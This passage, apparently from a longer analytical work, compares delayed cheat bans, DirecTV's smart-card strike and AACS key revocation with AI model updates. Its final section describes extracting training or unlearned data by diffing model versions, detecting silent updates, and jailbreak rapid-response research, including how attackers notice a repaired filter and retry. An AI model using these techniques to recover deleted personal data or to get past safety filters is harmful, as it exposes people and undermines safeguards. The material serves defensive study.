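Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins, described this trade-off in a 2024 */dev* article on Riot's game League of Legends. Riot tracks how many games a cheater plays before a ban, and separately how many days a new cheat survives before Riot can detect it. If Riot bans cheaters too quickly, sellers update their cheats sooner, and new cheats survive longer. Riot had cut the number of games before a ban from more than 45 to fewer than 10, and the remaining delay was "mostly deliberate." In VALORANT, the median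 cheater in 2024 completed six games before a ban. For someone who plays three games a day, that is a delay of two days, which is worthwhile even if it saves Riot little detection time. A delay of three or four weeks would have to save far more. Riot's figures don't show how long detection would take without the delay.

The table also leaves out the effect of cheaters on other players. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) studied players of a game run by Kakao Games and reached the conclusion in its title. If cheaters who stay in the game turn some of their victims into cheaters, each day of delay does more harm than the table suggests. But fast bans also have a side effect. Koskinas reports that VALORANT cheaters who expect a ban within a few games now cheat as blatantly as they can until it comes.

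Delayed bans also make cheating harder to study. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), which presents a cheat detector for shooter games, used official bans to label the cheaters in its data. Most cheaters weren't banned on the day they cheated, so the study collected the ban list again 65 days later to find those it had mislabeled as honest.

### Blocks, waves and limits during play

Game companies now combine immediate and delayed responses. Many block well-known methods. When Collins, Muench and Chothia tried common cheating tools, games often blocked the tools without banning the account. A block protects other players immediately, but Koskinas warns that it also lets a cheater try one variation after another until something works.

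Blocking works better when cheaters can't easily find a variation that gets through. Some VALORANT players bought cards that read the game's memory without going through the computer's processor. In May 2026, Riot openly disabled such devices, some of which reportedly cost up to $6,000 (IBTimes UK's *Valorant Cheaters Furious After Riot Blocks $6,000 Hardware Used For Hacks*). According to Windows Report's *Riot Sparks Legal Debate After Vanguard Bricks Expensive DMA Cheat Cards*, Vanguard now uses a computer feature that controls which parts of memory a device can reach. Earlier checks tried to recognize the cards, and makers responded by disguising them as ordinary hardware such as network cards. If the new restriction applies to every device, a disguise won't help, and Riot loses little if sellers know about the restriction.

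Companies still use waves for new checks. Blizzard bans about 1,000 Overwatch accounts a week between waves, and it announced one wave of more than 10,000. EA (2024) combines regular waves with individual bans in Apex Legends, for an average of more than 100,000 bans a month. Insider Gaming reports that the developer of Escape from Tarkov says it runs ban waves every day. The developer banned 25,000 players in the first quarter of 2026, 54% of them for cheating. A daily wave does little to hide when a cheat was detected, since a seller with marked accounts can learn within a day which versions it hit.

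Other measures limit the harm while a cheater is still playing. Rocket League (2026) announced in April that it cancels a match, without changing anyone's rank, if its new anti-cheat software detects a violation during play. Counter-Strike 2 also cancels matches when VAC detects a cheater live. This spares the other players, but a cheat seller learns that the cheat was detected as quickly as with an immediate ban.

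Call of Duty restricts whom suspected cheaters can play with and can make a cheater's weapon disappear. Generación Xbox reports that the game used to apply these restrictions silently but now tells the players affected. PC Gamer's *Team Ricochet is combating cheaters in Call of Duty Black Ops 6* quotes a player who complained that only normal players suffer from the restrictions, because cheaters just open new accounts.

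Riot's "Ranked Rollback" reduces the harm that delayed bans do to other players without warning cheat sellers any earlier. When Riot bans a cheater, it restores the ranking points that other players lost in that cheater's games, though it can't restore the time they spent playing them.

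## Revoking stolen keys in pay television and film discs

Pay-television companies and film studios give every customer a secret key, hidden in a smart card or disc player. Pirates who extract a key can watch for free or copy films. The company can revoke a stolen key, but the pirates then know it has been found and start looking for another. Game companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to delay bans.

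### DirecTV's sixty-three updates

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, sent the same signal to every home. Each receiver had a smart card with a small processor and memory, which held the code that decided which channels the household could watch. Pirates reprogrammed these cards to unlock every channel. Keough reports in *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft* that a hacked card cost $150 to $300. Selling one was legal in Canada, where DirecTV had no license to broadcast.

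The receivers sent nothing back except billing information over a telephone line, so DirecTV couldn't tell who was using a hacked card. It could only send instructions to every card at once, written so that they damaged only hacked cards. Pirates received the same instructions and could study them.

The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* describes a four-year contest over the H card, which came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. DirecTV first broadcast a program that searched each card for hacked code and damaged the software on any card that had it. Pirates responded by making their hacked cards read-only, so the program couldn't change them. DirecTV then sent every card a few bytes of new data and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. To keep watching, a pirate had to add the new bytes by hand or make the card writable again.

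DirecTV kept sending these updates for months, and had made 63 by the time it stopped in November 2000. By then the pirates had noticed that the bytes formed a program. After analyzing it, they predicted that it would let DirecTV permanently disable their cards on command. DirecTV gave the command on Sunday, 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The command put an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that nobody can rewrite. According to Slashdot's *DirecTV's Secret War On Hackers*, the first eight bytes of every hacked card now read "GAME OVER."

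Splitting the program into 63 parts hid its purpose only for a while, but the plan still worked because a card without the latest bytes immediately stopped decoding television, so pirates couldn't refuse the parts. Even someone who expected the card to eventually stop working did better by accepting the update and watching until then. The only good alternative was to imitate a card with a personal computer, and the strike reportedly didn't affect people who did that.

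DirecTV could have triggered the program in November and didn't explain why it waited. One pirate told The Register that the delay was "a big mystery." Waiting gave pirates two more months to prepare, but they expected repairs to take weeks, so triggering the program a week before the game left many of them unable to watch it. The timing fits Axelrod's rule of saving a surprise for high stakes.

Nobody could count the disabled cards, for the same reason that DirecTV couldn't find their owners. The Register wrote of thousands of hacked H cards in the United States alone. Slashdot's account gives an estimate of 100,000 cards and says that pirates lost 98% of their ability to steal the signal. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* reports that more than 200,000 people were cut off, most of them in Canada, and Keough writes of hundreds of thousands of cards. A pirate website quoted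 in Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* estimated that the strike hit 75 to 80% of hacked cards. DirecTV gave no figure but called the strike "by far our most successful effort."

The count for an earlier shutdown is more reliable because DirecTV knew in advance which cards were involved. According to the Department of Justice, undercover agents sold 3,577 hacked cards with DirecTV's help, and DirecTV shut down those sold through the agents' website in July 1999.

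Soon after the Super Bowl, a programmer was testing a workaround and dozens of websites were offering repairs. The workaround, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*, connected the receiver to a personal computer that imitated a genuine card, kept the hacked card away from the satellite signal and masked its damaged parts. This also protected the card against later strikes, but it required a spare computer, two other pieces of hardware and several programs.

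Keough reports that repairing a card could cost as much as buying one. After the strike, a trade publisher estimated that 500,000 people in the US and Canada were still stealing satellite television. DirecTV's spokesman called such strikes "a short-term solution." The strikes made piracy more expensive and less reliable for people who had bought a card to save money, but people willing to keep a computer next to the television could continue pirating.

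### Discs already in the shops

AACS, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, also lets the system's owner revoke stolen keys. Financial Cryptography's *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007) explains that AACS is a form of *broadcast encryption*, which satellite television has also used. The sender encrypts a message so that every device can decrypt it except those the sender excludes.

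Metzger (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, argues that revoking stolen keys works well for satellite television and badly for discs. When a broadcaster revokes a card, the only programs still exposed are those already on their way to subscribers. Pirates whose key is revoked can't go back for last month's programs, so they need a constant supply of new keys. But a revoked disc key still opens every disc the studios have already sold, along with those in warehouses and in production. A broadcaster can also send its subscribers new cards, whereas the studios have no continuing relationship with most people who own a disc player.

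J. Alex Halderman and Ed Felten of Princeton explained the system in *AACS*, a series of posts on the Freedom to Tinker blog in early 2007. Each film has a *title key* that decrypts it, and the disc's header contains this key in encrypted form. Each player has a set of *device keys*, which it uses, through several intermediate keys, to recover the title key. A pirate who extracts the device keys from one player can find the title key of any disc that player can play. Anyone else with the same disc can then use the title key to copy the film.

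To revoke a player, the authority that runs AACS changes the headers of new discs so that the player's device keys don't work on them. The player can still open all the older discs, and so can anyone who has stolen its keys.

The authority can revoke one player without affecting any other, although the system has room for about two billion (2³¹). A header that listed every permitted player would be far too long, so the published scheme treats the players as the tips of a branching tree. It has a key for each group made up of everyone on one branch except those on a smaller branch within it, and every player can work out the keys of the groups it belongs to. To exclude one player, the header needs a single entry, for the group that contains everyone else.

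Slides from an Electronic Frontier Foundation talk at the 2007 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, give the general cost. Excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, and 1.25r on average, so a header that excludes 1,000 players needs about 1,250 entries. With N players in the system, each has to store

½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1

keys, which comes to 497 when N is 2³¹.

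### A pirate's website as an oracle

A pirate who publishes stolen device keys lets anyone decrypt every existing disc, but also shows the authority which keys to revoke. Publishing only title keys unlocks fewer films and reveals less to the authority. Halderman describes another option, a website where anyone can upload a disc's header and get back the title key, while the device keys stay on the pirate's computer.

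The website's answers depend on which device keys the pirate has, so it is an oracle like Vaudenay's server, except that here the attacker runs it and the defender probes it. The authority creates a header that about half of all players can decrypt, and uploads it without pressing a disc. The answer shows which half the stolen keys came from, and each further header halves the suspects again, as in the marketplace scammer's search. With two billion possible players, 31 headers are enough to find the one whose keys were stolen.

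Commenters on Halderman's post suggested ways for the pirate to resist. A website with keys from three players could answer only when all three can decrypt the header. Halderman replied that this would make the search about three times as long, because the authority could find the players one at a time. Random refusals would also slow the search, as noise slowed the scammer's.

Another commenter proposed that the operator wait two weeks before answering. The authority could still find the player by uploading all 31 test headers at once, as the scammer did with three accounts, but the operator would have two weeks to notice that people were submitting different headers for the same film.

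The best suggestion was to answer only genuine headers. The operator could buy a few discs, see which players their headers exclude, and refuse any upload with a different list. The authority's made-up headers would stand out because they exclude half of all players, which no disc on sale could do.

AACS has a second tracing method that doesn't need made-up headers. A disc can contain different versions of some moments in the film, perhaps with an extra twinkle in a character's eye, and players with different *sequence keys* show different versions. Anyone who copies enough films from one player therefore leaves a pattern that the authority can trace. But in February 2007, Felten wrote on Freedom to Tinker that he and Halderman had not seen any disc that used this method.

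The authority had also neglected to vary the *processing keys*, a type of intermediate key, from disc to disc. Every disc so far listed the same 512, and each player could calculate only one of them. When a hacker known as Arnezami published one that month, the authority could narrow its source to 0.2% of all possible players, but that single key also opened every disc on sale. If different discs had used different sets, Arnezami would have had to publish many keys, and each would have narrowed the search further. Felten called the neglect a mystery. One commenter saw no need for tracing because everyone knew that the hackers were using two PC programs, WinDVD and PowerDVD.

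### Why the authority might hold back

In another post on Freedom to Tinker, Halderman explained why an authority may do better not to revoke a player even when it knows that pirates have broken it. Suppose a group of pirates keeps one player's device keys secret but posts the title keys of a few discs each week. If the authority revokes the player, the group has no further reason to keep the device keys secret. It can then publish them, which opens all the older discs, including those whose title keys it never posted.

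To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose 150 older discs are still secure, and the protection on each is worth another $20,000 in sales, for a total of $3 million. The protection on a new disc is worth $100,000, and the authority plans 15 weeks ahead.

| New discs the pirates open each week | Loss if the authority holds back | Loss if it revokes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
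| 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| 3 | $4.5 million | $3 million |

The authority should revoke only if the pirates open more than two new discs a week. Halderman predicts that pirates who understand this will release title keys at a rate just below the threshold.

In Aumann and Maschler's games, the informed player holds back to keep the opponent ignorant. Here the authority would have reason to hold back even if the pirates knew it had found them, because they can retaliate. A commenter added that revocation would reveal that somebody had infiltrated the group. Another commenter, replying to a later post, proposed making the bargain explicit: the pirates would release each title key only a month or two after the film came out, and would publish their device keys if the authority ever revoked them.

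How much this should restrain the authority depends on what old discs are worth. One commenter pointed out that a film earns most of its money in the days and weeks after release. If the protection on an older disc is worth only $5,000, revocation costs $750,000 and is the better choice even when the pirates open one new disc a week. Metzger values old discs more highly because studios want to charge different prices in different regions, keep films off the internet, and sell people the same film again in a later format. He argues that a disc opened after three months defeats these aims as thoroughly as one opened after three days.

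The authority also represents companies that want different things. A studio with many unopened films benefits if the authority holds back, while one about to release a blockbuster wants the broken player revoked at once. Player makers have a further reason to oppose revocation, since it may leave their customers with machines that can't play new films.

### A race between pirates and sales

Halderman's game has only one broken player. In the model Felten presented on Freedom to Tinker, pirates keep breaking new players, and the question is how much money the studios can make between breaks.

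The model counts only the revenue that depends on AACS, which is what the studios would earn if nobody could defeat AACS minus what they would earn if it had no effect. For each disc, this revenue declines exponentially from release with time constant L, so about 63% of it comes within time L of release. Pirates break a new player every C days on average, at random times. They can use it to open all existing discs, which ends this revenue from those discs, but the authority then revokes that player for all future discs.

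Pirates who break a player just after a revocation do little damage by using it immediately, because few new discs have come out. Felten found that their best strategy is to wait until a certain time has passed since the last revocation, which he calls the *release window*, and then open everything. The fraction of the protected revenue that the studios keep is approximately

C / (C + L).

The formula is exact for pirates who don't wait at all. Each dollar of protected revenue arrives at a random time after the disc's release, averaging L. The pirates' next success also comes after a random time, averaging C. The studio gets the dollar only if it arrives before the pirates succeed, and the chance of that is C/(C + L).

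If pirates break a player every two weeks on average and L is eight weeks, the studios keep 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the two figures are reversed, they keep 80%. The release window makes only a small difference. In the first case, if the pirates stop looking for new players whenever they already have one, their best window is about a week and a half, which lowers the studios' share from 20% to about 18%.

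Felten had no good data but guessed that C would be weeks and L months, in which case the studios would lose most of the money. A commenter thought L was shorter, because no film on Billboard's list of the ten best-selling DVDs had been there more than five weeks. With L at two and a half weeks and C at two, the studios would keep 44% of the money.

A more basic objection is that studios earn money from films that anyone can copy. Under Felten's formula, studios earn nothing from protection if pirates can break players instantly, but studios still used the encryption on ordinary DVDs years after hackers had defeated it. Ian G (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, noted that revenue doesn't stop when someone announces a crack. One commenter proposed dividing the value of protection into two parts. The first comes from deterring people who don't want the trouble of getting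 around even weak encryption, and studios would keep it whatever hackers did. The second is the extra value of encryption that nobody can break, and the formula would apply only to that.

Protection can also reduce sales. Felten mentions that he and Halderman couldn't watch their own HD DVDs on their computers, because AACS didn't accept the video cards.

Metzger (2007), in *AACS and Processing Key*, suggested that pirates would do the most damage by publishing one key every two months or so. They would need only sixty keys over ten years, and each would spoil all the discs then in warehouses or in production. Klimov (2007), replying on the same mailing list, thought it more likely that hackers wanted to be the first to solve the puzzle and would therefore publish as soon as they could. Metzger answered that a system's security shouldn't depend on hackers publishing right away, because they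 can change their timing with no extra effort.

Allen (2007) asked whether breaking one machine would make it easy to break another of the same model. If so, C would drop sharply after the first success, and revoking individual machines would gain the studios little time. The authority could revoke the whole model, but that would punish thousands of honest owners. In reply, Finney (2007) thought the answer depended on the method, since few people would be able to repeat one that meant unsoldering chips. He also doubted that a loose collection of people with different motives could coordinate a series of releases. Each revocation would disable a machine worth several hundred dollars, which somebody would have to replace.

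### The 2007 revocation

By January 2007, hackers were extracting title keys from WinDVD, which left them in the computer's memory after playing a disc. Felten reported on Freedom to Tinker that websites soon claimed to have keys for about fifty discs, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon. In February, Arnezami found a processing key that could be used to decrypt the rest. *More AACS Cracking* (2007), on Schneier on Security, noted that the designers of AACS, the discs' encryption system, had expected such attacks, and that the interesting thing would be how well the system recovered.

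Klimov was right about these hackers, who published most of their findings immediately. Halderman's reason for the authority to hold back no longer applied, because there were no secure old discs left to protect.

In April the authority announced that the makers of the affected programs were issuing free updates with new keys, so that honest customers could still play discs once it revoked the old ones. Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains that new keys alone would have been useless, because hackers could have extracted them in exactly the same way. The makers also had to restructure their software, which probably explains why the response took months. Felten guessed that hackers would need about three weeks to find the new keys. (CDRinfo reported that a way around the WinDVD update was already circulating. Commenters on Felten's post pointed out that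 a much-reported attack on an Xbox disc drive, which some articles had treated as such a workaround, didn't reveal the program's new device keys.)

The first discs to exclude the old keys were due in shops on 22 May. People who got copies early confirmed that the leaked keys didn't work on them. But about a week before then, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its program AnyDVD to copy the new discs. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reports that someone had already demonstrated this on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy.

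SlySoft could be ready this early because device keys belong to players, not discs, so a key that the authority hasn't revoked also opens future discs. According to Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player, kept it secret, and used it only after the authority had revoked all the others.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. More than a month had passed since the authority announced the software updates, and by Felten's estimate that was long enough to break an updated player from scratch. But whenever SlySoft found its key, it had no reason to use it before May. The leaked keys still opened every disc on sale, and using a new one would only have let the authority start revoking it sooner.

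In Felten's model, C is the average time between one broken player and the next, so it can't be negative. Markowitz (2007), in *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release*, asked what happens when C drops below zero, but pirates can open a disc before its release without a negative C. Even if they need months to break each player, they can use a key they have in reserve.

A more serious problem for the model was the time that revocation took. Felten assumed that the authority could revoke a player as soon as pirates used it. In fact, its license agreement gave player makers ninety days' notice, so new discs would remain open to SlySoft's key until at least August. The model is easy to adapt. Suppose revocation takes 13 weeks, and pirates start using another key as soon as the last one stops working, if they have found one by then. These are the studios' shares:

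| Weeks between broken players (C) | Time constant of a disc's sales in weeks (L) | Immediate revocation | Revocation after 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20% | Almost 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 9% |
| 26 | 2 | 93% | 51% |

Pirates who need eight weeks on average to break a player have an 80% chance of breaking another during the 13-week wait. The studios would keep half the money only if pirates needed about six months. (The figures would be somewhat lower if pirates also saved any extra keys they found.)

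Freedom to Tinker wrote that the authority might shorten the notice period, but expected mastering and shipping discs to take at least several weeks. DirecTV, by contrast, had disabled pirates' cards in one evening.

Finding SlySoft's key was probably easy, because SlySoft sold a program and couldn't see what its customers did with it, whereas a pirate who runs a website can inspect every header that someone uploads. The authority could buy AnyDVD and, as one commenter explained, test it on specially made discs that each allowed only half of the remaining players.

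Unlike the pirates in Halderman's game, SlySoft also had a reason to keep a key secret even after the authority revoked it. If it published the key, others could give away for free what it was selling. The threat of publication, which might have made the authority hold back, was therefore weaker from a business than from hobbyists, though one commenter expected hackers to extract the keys from AnyDVD itself.

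### AACS after 2007

The authority originally planned to update keys every 18 months, according to CDRinfo. By the end of 2007, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's slides, SlySoft was breaking new disc headers faster than the authority could update them. The slides conclude that AACS wouldn't stop large-scale piracy but gave its owners considerable control over who could make players. Freedom to Tinker's *Next-Gen DVD Encryption* had predicted both results.

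Toshiba abandoned HD DVD in 2008, and Blu-ray kept AACS. Some Blu-ray discs also used BD+, a further layer of protection. SlySoft closed in 2016, but some of its developers continued to sell AnyDVD under the name RedFox. Ultra HD Blu-ray, released the same year, uses a revised version of AACS.

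## Updates to AI models and their safeguards

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, much as DirecTV could reach all its customers' cards in one evening. Companies update models to add newer data, to remove text on request, and to stop misuse they have discovered. Someone who compares a model's answers before and after an update may be able to work out which data the company added or removed. If a trick for getting forbidden answers suddenly stops working, the person using it learns that the company has probably found it. Researchers have measured how much updates reveal about training data since at least 2019, but tests in which attackers can react to a changing safeguard are more recent.

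### Comparing two versions of a model

Patch diffing works on ordinary software because a repair changes a few functions that an expert can read. Retraining an AI model slightly changes millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read off what each one does. But anyone with access to both versions can ask them the same questions and compare the answers. Many models give their answers as probabilities, and training on an example usually raises the probabilities of answers that match it. If a model that predicts the next word gave "Thursday" a 2% chance of following "the merger closes on" last month and gives it 40% today, the new training data probably mentioned the merger.

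Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this in *Updates-Leak* (2019) on models that sort data into categories. The models classified handwritten digits, small color photographs, and places in New York, the last from the times when Instagram users checked in. After training each model on 5,000 or 10,000 examples, the researchers updated it with one more. The attacker then ran the same 100 examples through the old and new versions. With ten categories, each example produces ten probabilities, so the attacker had 1,000 differences to work from.

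To learn what these differences meant, the attacker trained a similar model, updated 10,000 copies of it with one known example each, and trained another network to guess the example from the differences. On the real target, this network correctly identified the new example's category for 96% of the photographs, 97% of the places and 68% of the digits. Random guessing would have been right about 10% of the time for photographs and digits and 29% for places. The attacker could also produce a rough version of a new photograph, with about half the error of a random photograph from the same category. When the update contained 100 photographs, the attacker identified the most common category 29% of the time, almost three times the rate of chance.

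An update to a language model can give away whole sentences. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, score a phrase by how much the update raised the probability of each word, given the words before it:

score = sum over all words of [P_new(word | earlier words) − P_old(word | earlier words)].

A five-word phrase can score at most 5. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ such phrases, far too many to check, so the search builds phrases one word at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring beginnings.

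The researchers trained one model on Reddit comments and another on the same comments plus messages from a discussion group about Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey," the search returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. That sentence appeared six times in the added messages and never in the Reddit comments. An equivalent search of the new model alone did not find it in the first 10,000 results. When the added messages were about ice hockey, the search needed no starting word to produce phrases such as "Minnesota North Stars playoff." A phrase like this reveals the topic of the added messages even if none of them contains it.

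Mixing in harmless data barely helped. An invented sentence that the researchers planted in the new data scored 3.04, and adding as much ordinary text as the old model had learned from did not change the score. Training the model further on other data before releasing it worked much better, cutting the score in one test from 3.27 to 0.26. Outsiders then never see the model as it was right after training on the private data.

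This remedy helps less when a company trains a public model on its own emails. The original model is already on the internet, so any employee who can query the company's version can compare the two.

### What a deletion request can reveal

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. If a model was trained on the data, the company may also have to remove their influence on the model, which researchers call *unlearning*. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that unlearning can expose the person who asked for the erasure. If a hospital's model for treating a disease makes less confident predictions about one patient after a deletion, an attacker can infer that the patient's record was probably in the training data, and so that the patient probably has the disease.

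Chen and colleagues compared an attacker who saw only the old version of the model with one who saw both versions. Each score below is the chance that the attacker ranks a random deleted record above a random record that the model never learned from, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and data | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, places in New York | 0.49 | 0.98 |
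| Decision tree, personal incomes | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet, photographs | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Simple image network, digits | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Small neural network, personal incomes | 0.50 | 0.51 |

How much information leaks depends heavily on the type of model. Removing one record can change the branches of a decision tree, for example, while the last two networks in the table leaked almost nothing.

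A company could collect deletion requests and process them together, as game companies do with bans. For logistic regression, deleting ten of 5,000 records at once lowered the attacker's score from 0.97 to 0.84. Bigger batches would hide each record better, but Chen and colleagues doubt that real companies often delete even 0.2% of their data at once.

Later attacks recover the deleted text itself. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, studied retraining without the deleted data, which most researchers considered the safest form of unlearning. They trained two open language models on a set of news articles, then went back to the starting point and repeated the training with a tenth of the text left out. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and tried to continue it one word at a time, choosing the word with the highest value of

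log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the two versions, and a w above 1 exaggerates the difference between them. Take w = 2, and suppose the next word is either "fracture" or "fever." The old version gives them 20% and 30%, and the new version gives them 5% and 30%. Someone with only the old version would choose "fever." The formula gives "fracture" a weight of 0.2²/0.05 = 0.8 and "fever" a weight of 0.3²/0.3 = 0.3, so the attacker chooses "fracture," the word that became less likely after the deletion.

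These are the shares of deleted news passages that the attacker completed in full:

| What the attacker has | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New version only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old version only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both versions | 22.4% | 43.8% |

The deletion protected people very well against attackers who had only the new version of the model. It left them more exposed to attackers who had saved the old version, though for Llama 2 most of the leak came from the old version itself. In a test on invented medical records, having both versions raised the attacker's success rate from 14% to 21%.

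A company can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, just as the film studios couldn't recall discs they had sold. If the company offers the model only through its own servers, the attacker's task is harder, because someone must have queried the old version about the right passages and saved the probabilities before the deletion.

Retraining a large model is very expensive, so companies mostly use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to make the unwanted text less likely. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack on this kind of unlearning that doesn't require knowing how any passage begins. The attacker compares the insides of the model before and after unlearning to see which words' entries changed, then assembles those words into sentences that are likely under the old version but not the new one. When the researchers deleted eight passages at a time from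 Llama 2 7B, the attack recovered between 90% and 96% of them in full, depending on the data and the method of unlearning. Using the old version alone recovered between 8% and 38%. With 128 passages deleted at once, the attack still recovered more than 70%.

In a test on a smaller model, the attack recovered 76% of passages when it had access to the model's internal numbers and 55% when it had only the probabilities of each word. Full retraining protected the passages much better than approximate unlearning, although a small fraction still leaked.

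The researchers in both studies used small models and trained them several times on the text shortly before deleting it, which encourages memorization. A commercial model trained on a sentence only once, among trillions of words, might leak much less. But larger models in *TRACE* generally leaked more than smaller ones because they memorize better. Neither study shows how much a deletion from one of today's leading models would reveal.

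### Differential privacy

The best-known defense is *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record. A training method F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr(F(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(F(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. If ε is 0.7, then e^ε is about 2, so apart from that allowance, no result is more than about twice as likely with a person's record as without it. An attacker who sees the finished model therefore can't become much more confident that the record was in the training data. Developers achieve this by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise.

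The defense works, but it can make the model much worse. At ε = 4.64, the attack by Chen and colleagues on logistic regression fell from a score of about 0.97 to 0.52, close to guessing. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that their search no longer recovered a planted sentence, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12% at ε = 5 and 13% at ε = 111. At ε = 111, e^ε is about 10⁴⁸, which guarantees practically nothing, so the noise protected the sentence better than the theory guarantees. Wu and colleagues tried similar noise and found that enough of it to weaken their attack also removed most of what the model had learned from the remaining articles.

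Protecting a whole update is even harder. For a group of k records, the guarantee's ε is k times as large, so for ten records an ε of 0.7 becomes 7, and the factor of 2 becomes about 1,100. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that if a guarantee meaningfully covered everything in an update, the new model couldn't be much more useful than the old one. That is acceptable for a deletion request, because one person's record should hardly matter to the model. A repaired safeguard, however, has to treat a certain kind of message differently because of a few examples, and differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on a few examples.

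Companies can also return less information with each answer. When Chen and colleagues' models gave only the most likely category, with no probability, the attack did little better than guessing. Returning only the highest probability left the attack almost as strong as before. Attackers can estimate missing probabilities by asking more questions, so this defense mainly increases the number of questions the comparison requires.

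### Noticing that a model has changed

Outsiders can cheaply detect unannounced updates to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that sends a model a very short request and records the probabilities for the next word or word fragment. If these shift by more than their usual variation, something has probably changed. The researchers tested 189 connections to models from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. For one provider, they counted nine changes across 14 connections, a rate of 2.2 per connection per year. Monitoring a model this way costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. It also distinguished changed models from unchanged ones better than those methods did.

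Such a test reveals when an update happened but not why. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which looks for changes using only the model's answers, notes that new hardware, different software or a misdirected request can also alter the output. An attacker who sees a shift therefore can't tell from it whether the company has repaired a safeguard or moved the model to another data center. Routine changes partly hide safety updates, though an attacker can remove much of the doubt by retrying an attack that used to work.

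Keeping updates secret also has a downside for honest users. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model a company serves may no longer be the one used in its published safety tests.

### Repairing a filter from one example

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to give answers its developer meant it to refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed that people had publicly broken even advanced defenses within hours of their release. They proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block each one, along with similar ones, rather than rely on a perfect defense.

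To test this, Peng and colleagues used six known jailbreak techniques against three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. A separate language model filtered each message before it reached the main model. The developer's side had as little as one successful example of each technique. Another model then tried to write 1,000 variations for each technique, in the same style as the example but with a different harmful request. The researchers call this *jailbreak proliferation*. The developer could use the variations, along with harmless messages, to improve the defense.

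Of the five defenses compared, retraining the filter worked best. With one example of each technique, it reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and that of modified versions the developer hadn't seen by 93.6%. A filter that used automatically written text patterns also stopped the original attacks well but did noticeably worse on the modified ones. Most of the benefit of retraining came from including variations of each example. When the filter learned only from repeated copies of the single example, 12% of attacks still got through, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

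Retraining only slightly increased refusals of harmless messages. The increase may be somewhat larger for messages from other sources, because the harmless messages used in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues suspect that the filter had partly adapted to that collection.

These results measure how well a repair protects against attackers who don't respond to it. The test attacks came from fixed sets, and the modified versions were the researchers' guesses at how attackers might adapt. No attacker in the benchmark could notice that the filter had changed, try something else and learn from the result. Lowd and Meek's test of retrained spam filters had the same limitation. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may find ways to exploit it, and leave the question to further research.

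An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still get through by making many of them. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 73% of the time. This estimate is rough because similar attempts tend to fail together, but it suggests that a quick repair is much more effective if the company also limits how many attempts a person can make, as Gmail did by making accounts expensive.

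The benchmark also assumes that the developer recognizes a jailbreak only after the model has answered, so the model gives at least one harmful answer before each repair. Peng and colleagues therefore think rapid response suits harms that require a long series of answers, and may be inadequate when a single answer could do great damage. However, an attacker who first tries a new technique on a trivial request, such as getting the model to swear, may reveal it to the developer before using it for anything dangerous.

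A developer has fewer ways to hide a repair than Facebook had with phishers, who couldn't see their victims' screens. Someone who asks a chatbot for forbidden instructions reads the reply themselves and notices a refusal within seconds. Delaying the repair would postpone that discovery, but the model would meanwhile keep giving out instructions that the developer can't take back. Delaying an account closure is easier to justify, provided the filter is already blocking the dangerous answers.

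### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Several studies in 2026 let both attacker and defender adapt. In *RvB* (2026), one AI system looks for a way past a filter, and another studies each successful attack, writes new rules and checks that harmless questions still get through. The filter blocked a growing share of attacks over the rounds. *DARWIN* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which the attacker keeps a growing collection of strategies and uses the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try after a failure. The developer then retrains the filter on the attacks. Both are mainly ways to strengthen a filter, and the defender learns everything the attacker discovers, whereas real attackers have no reason to share their discoveries.

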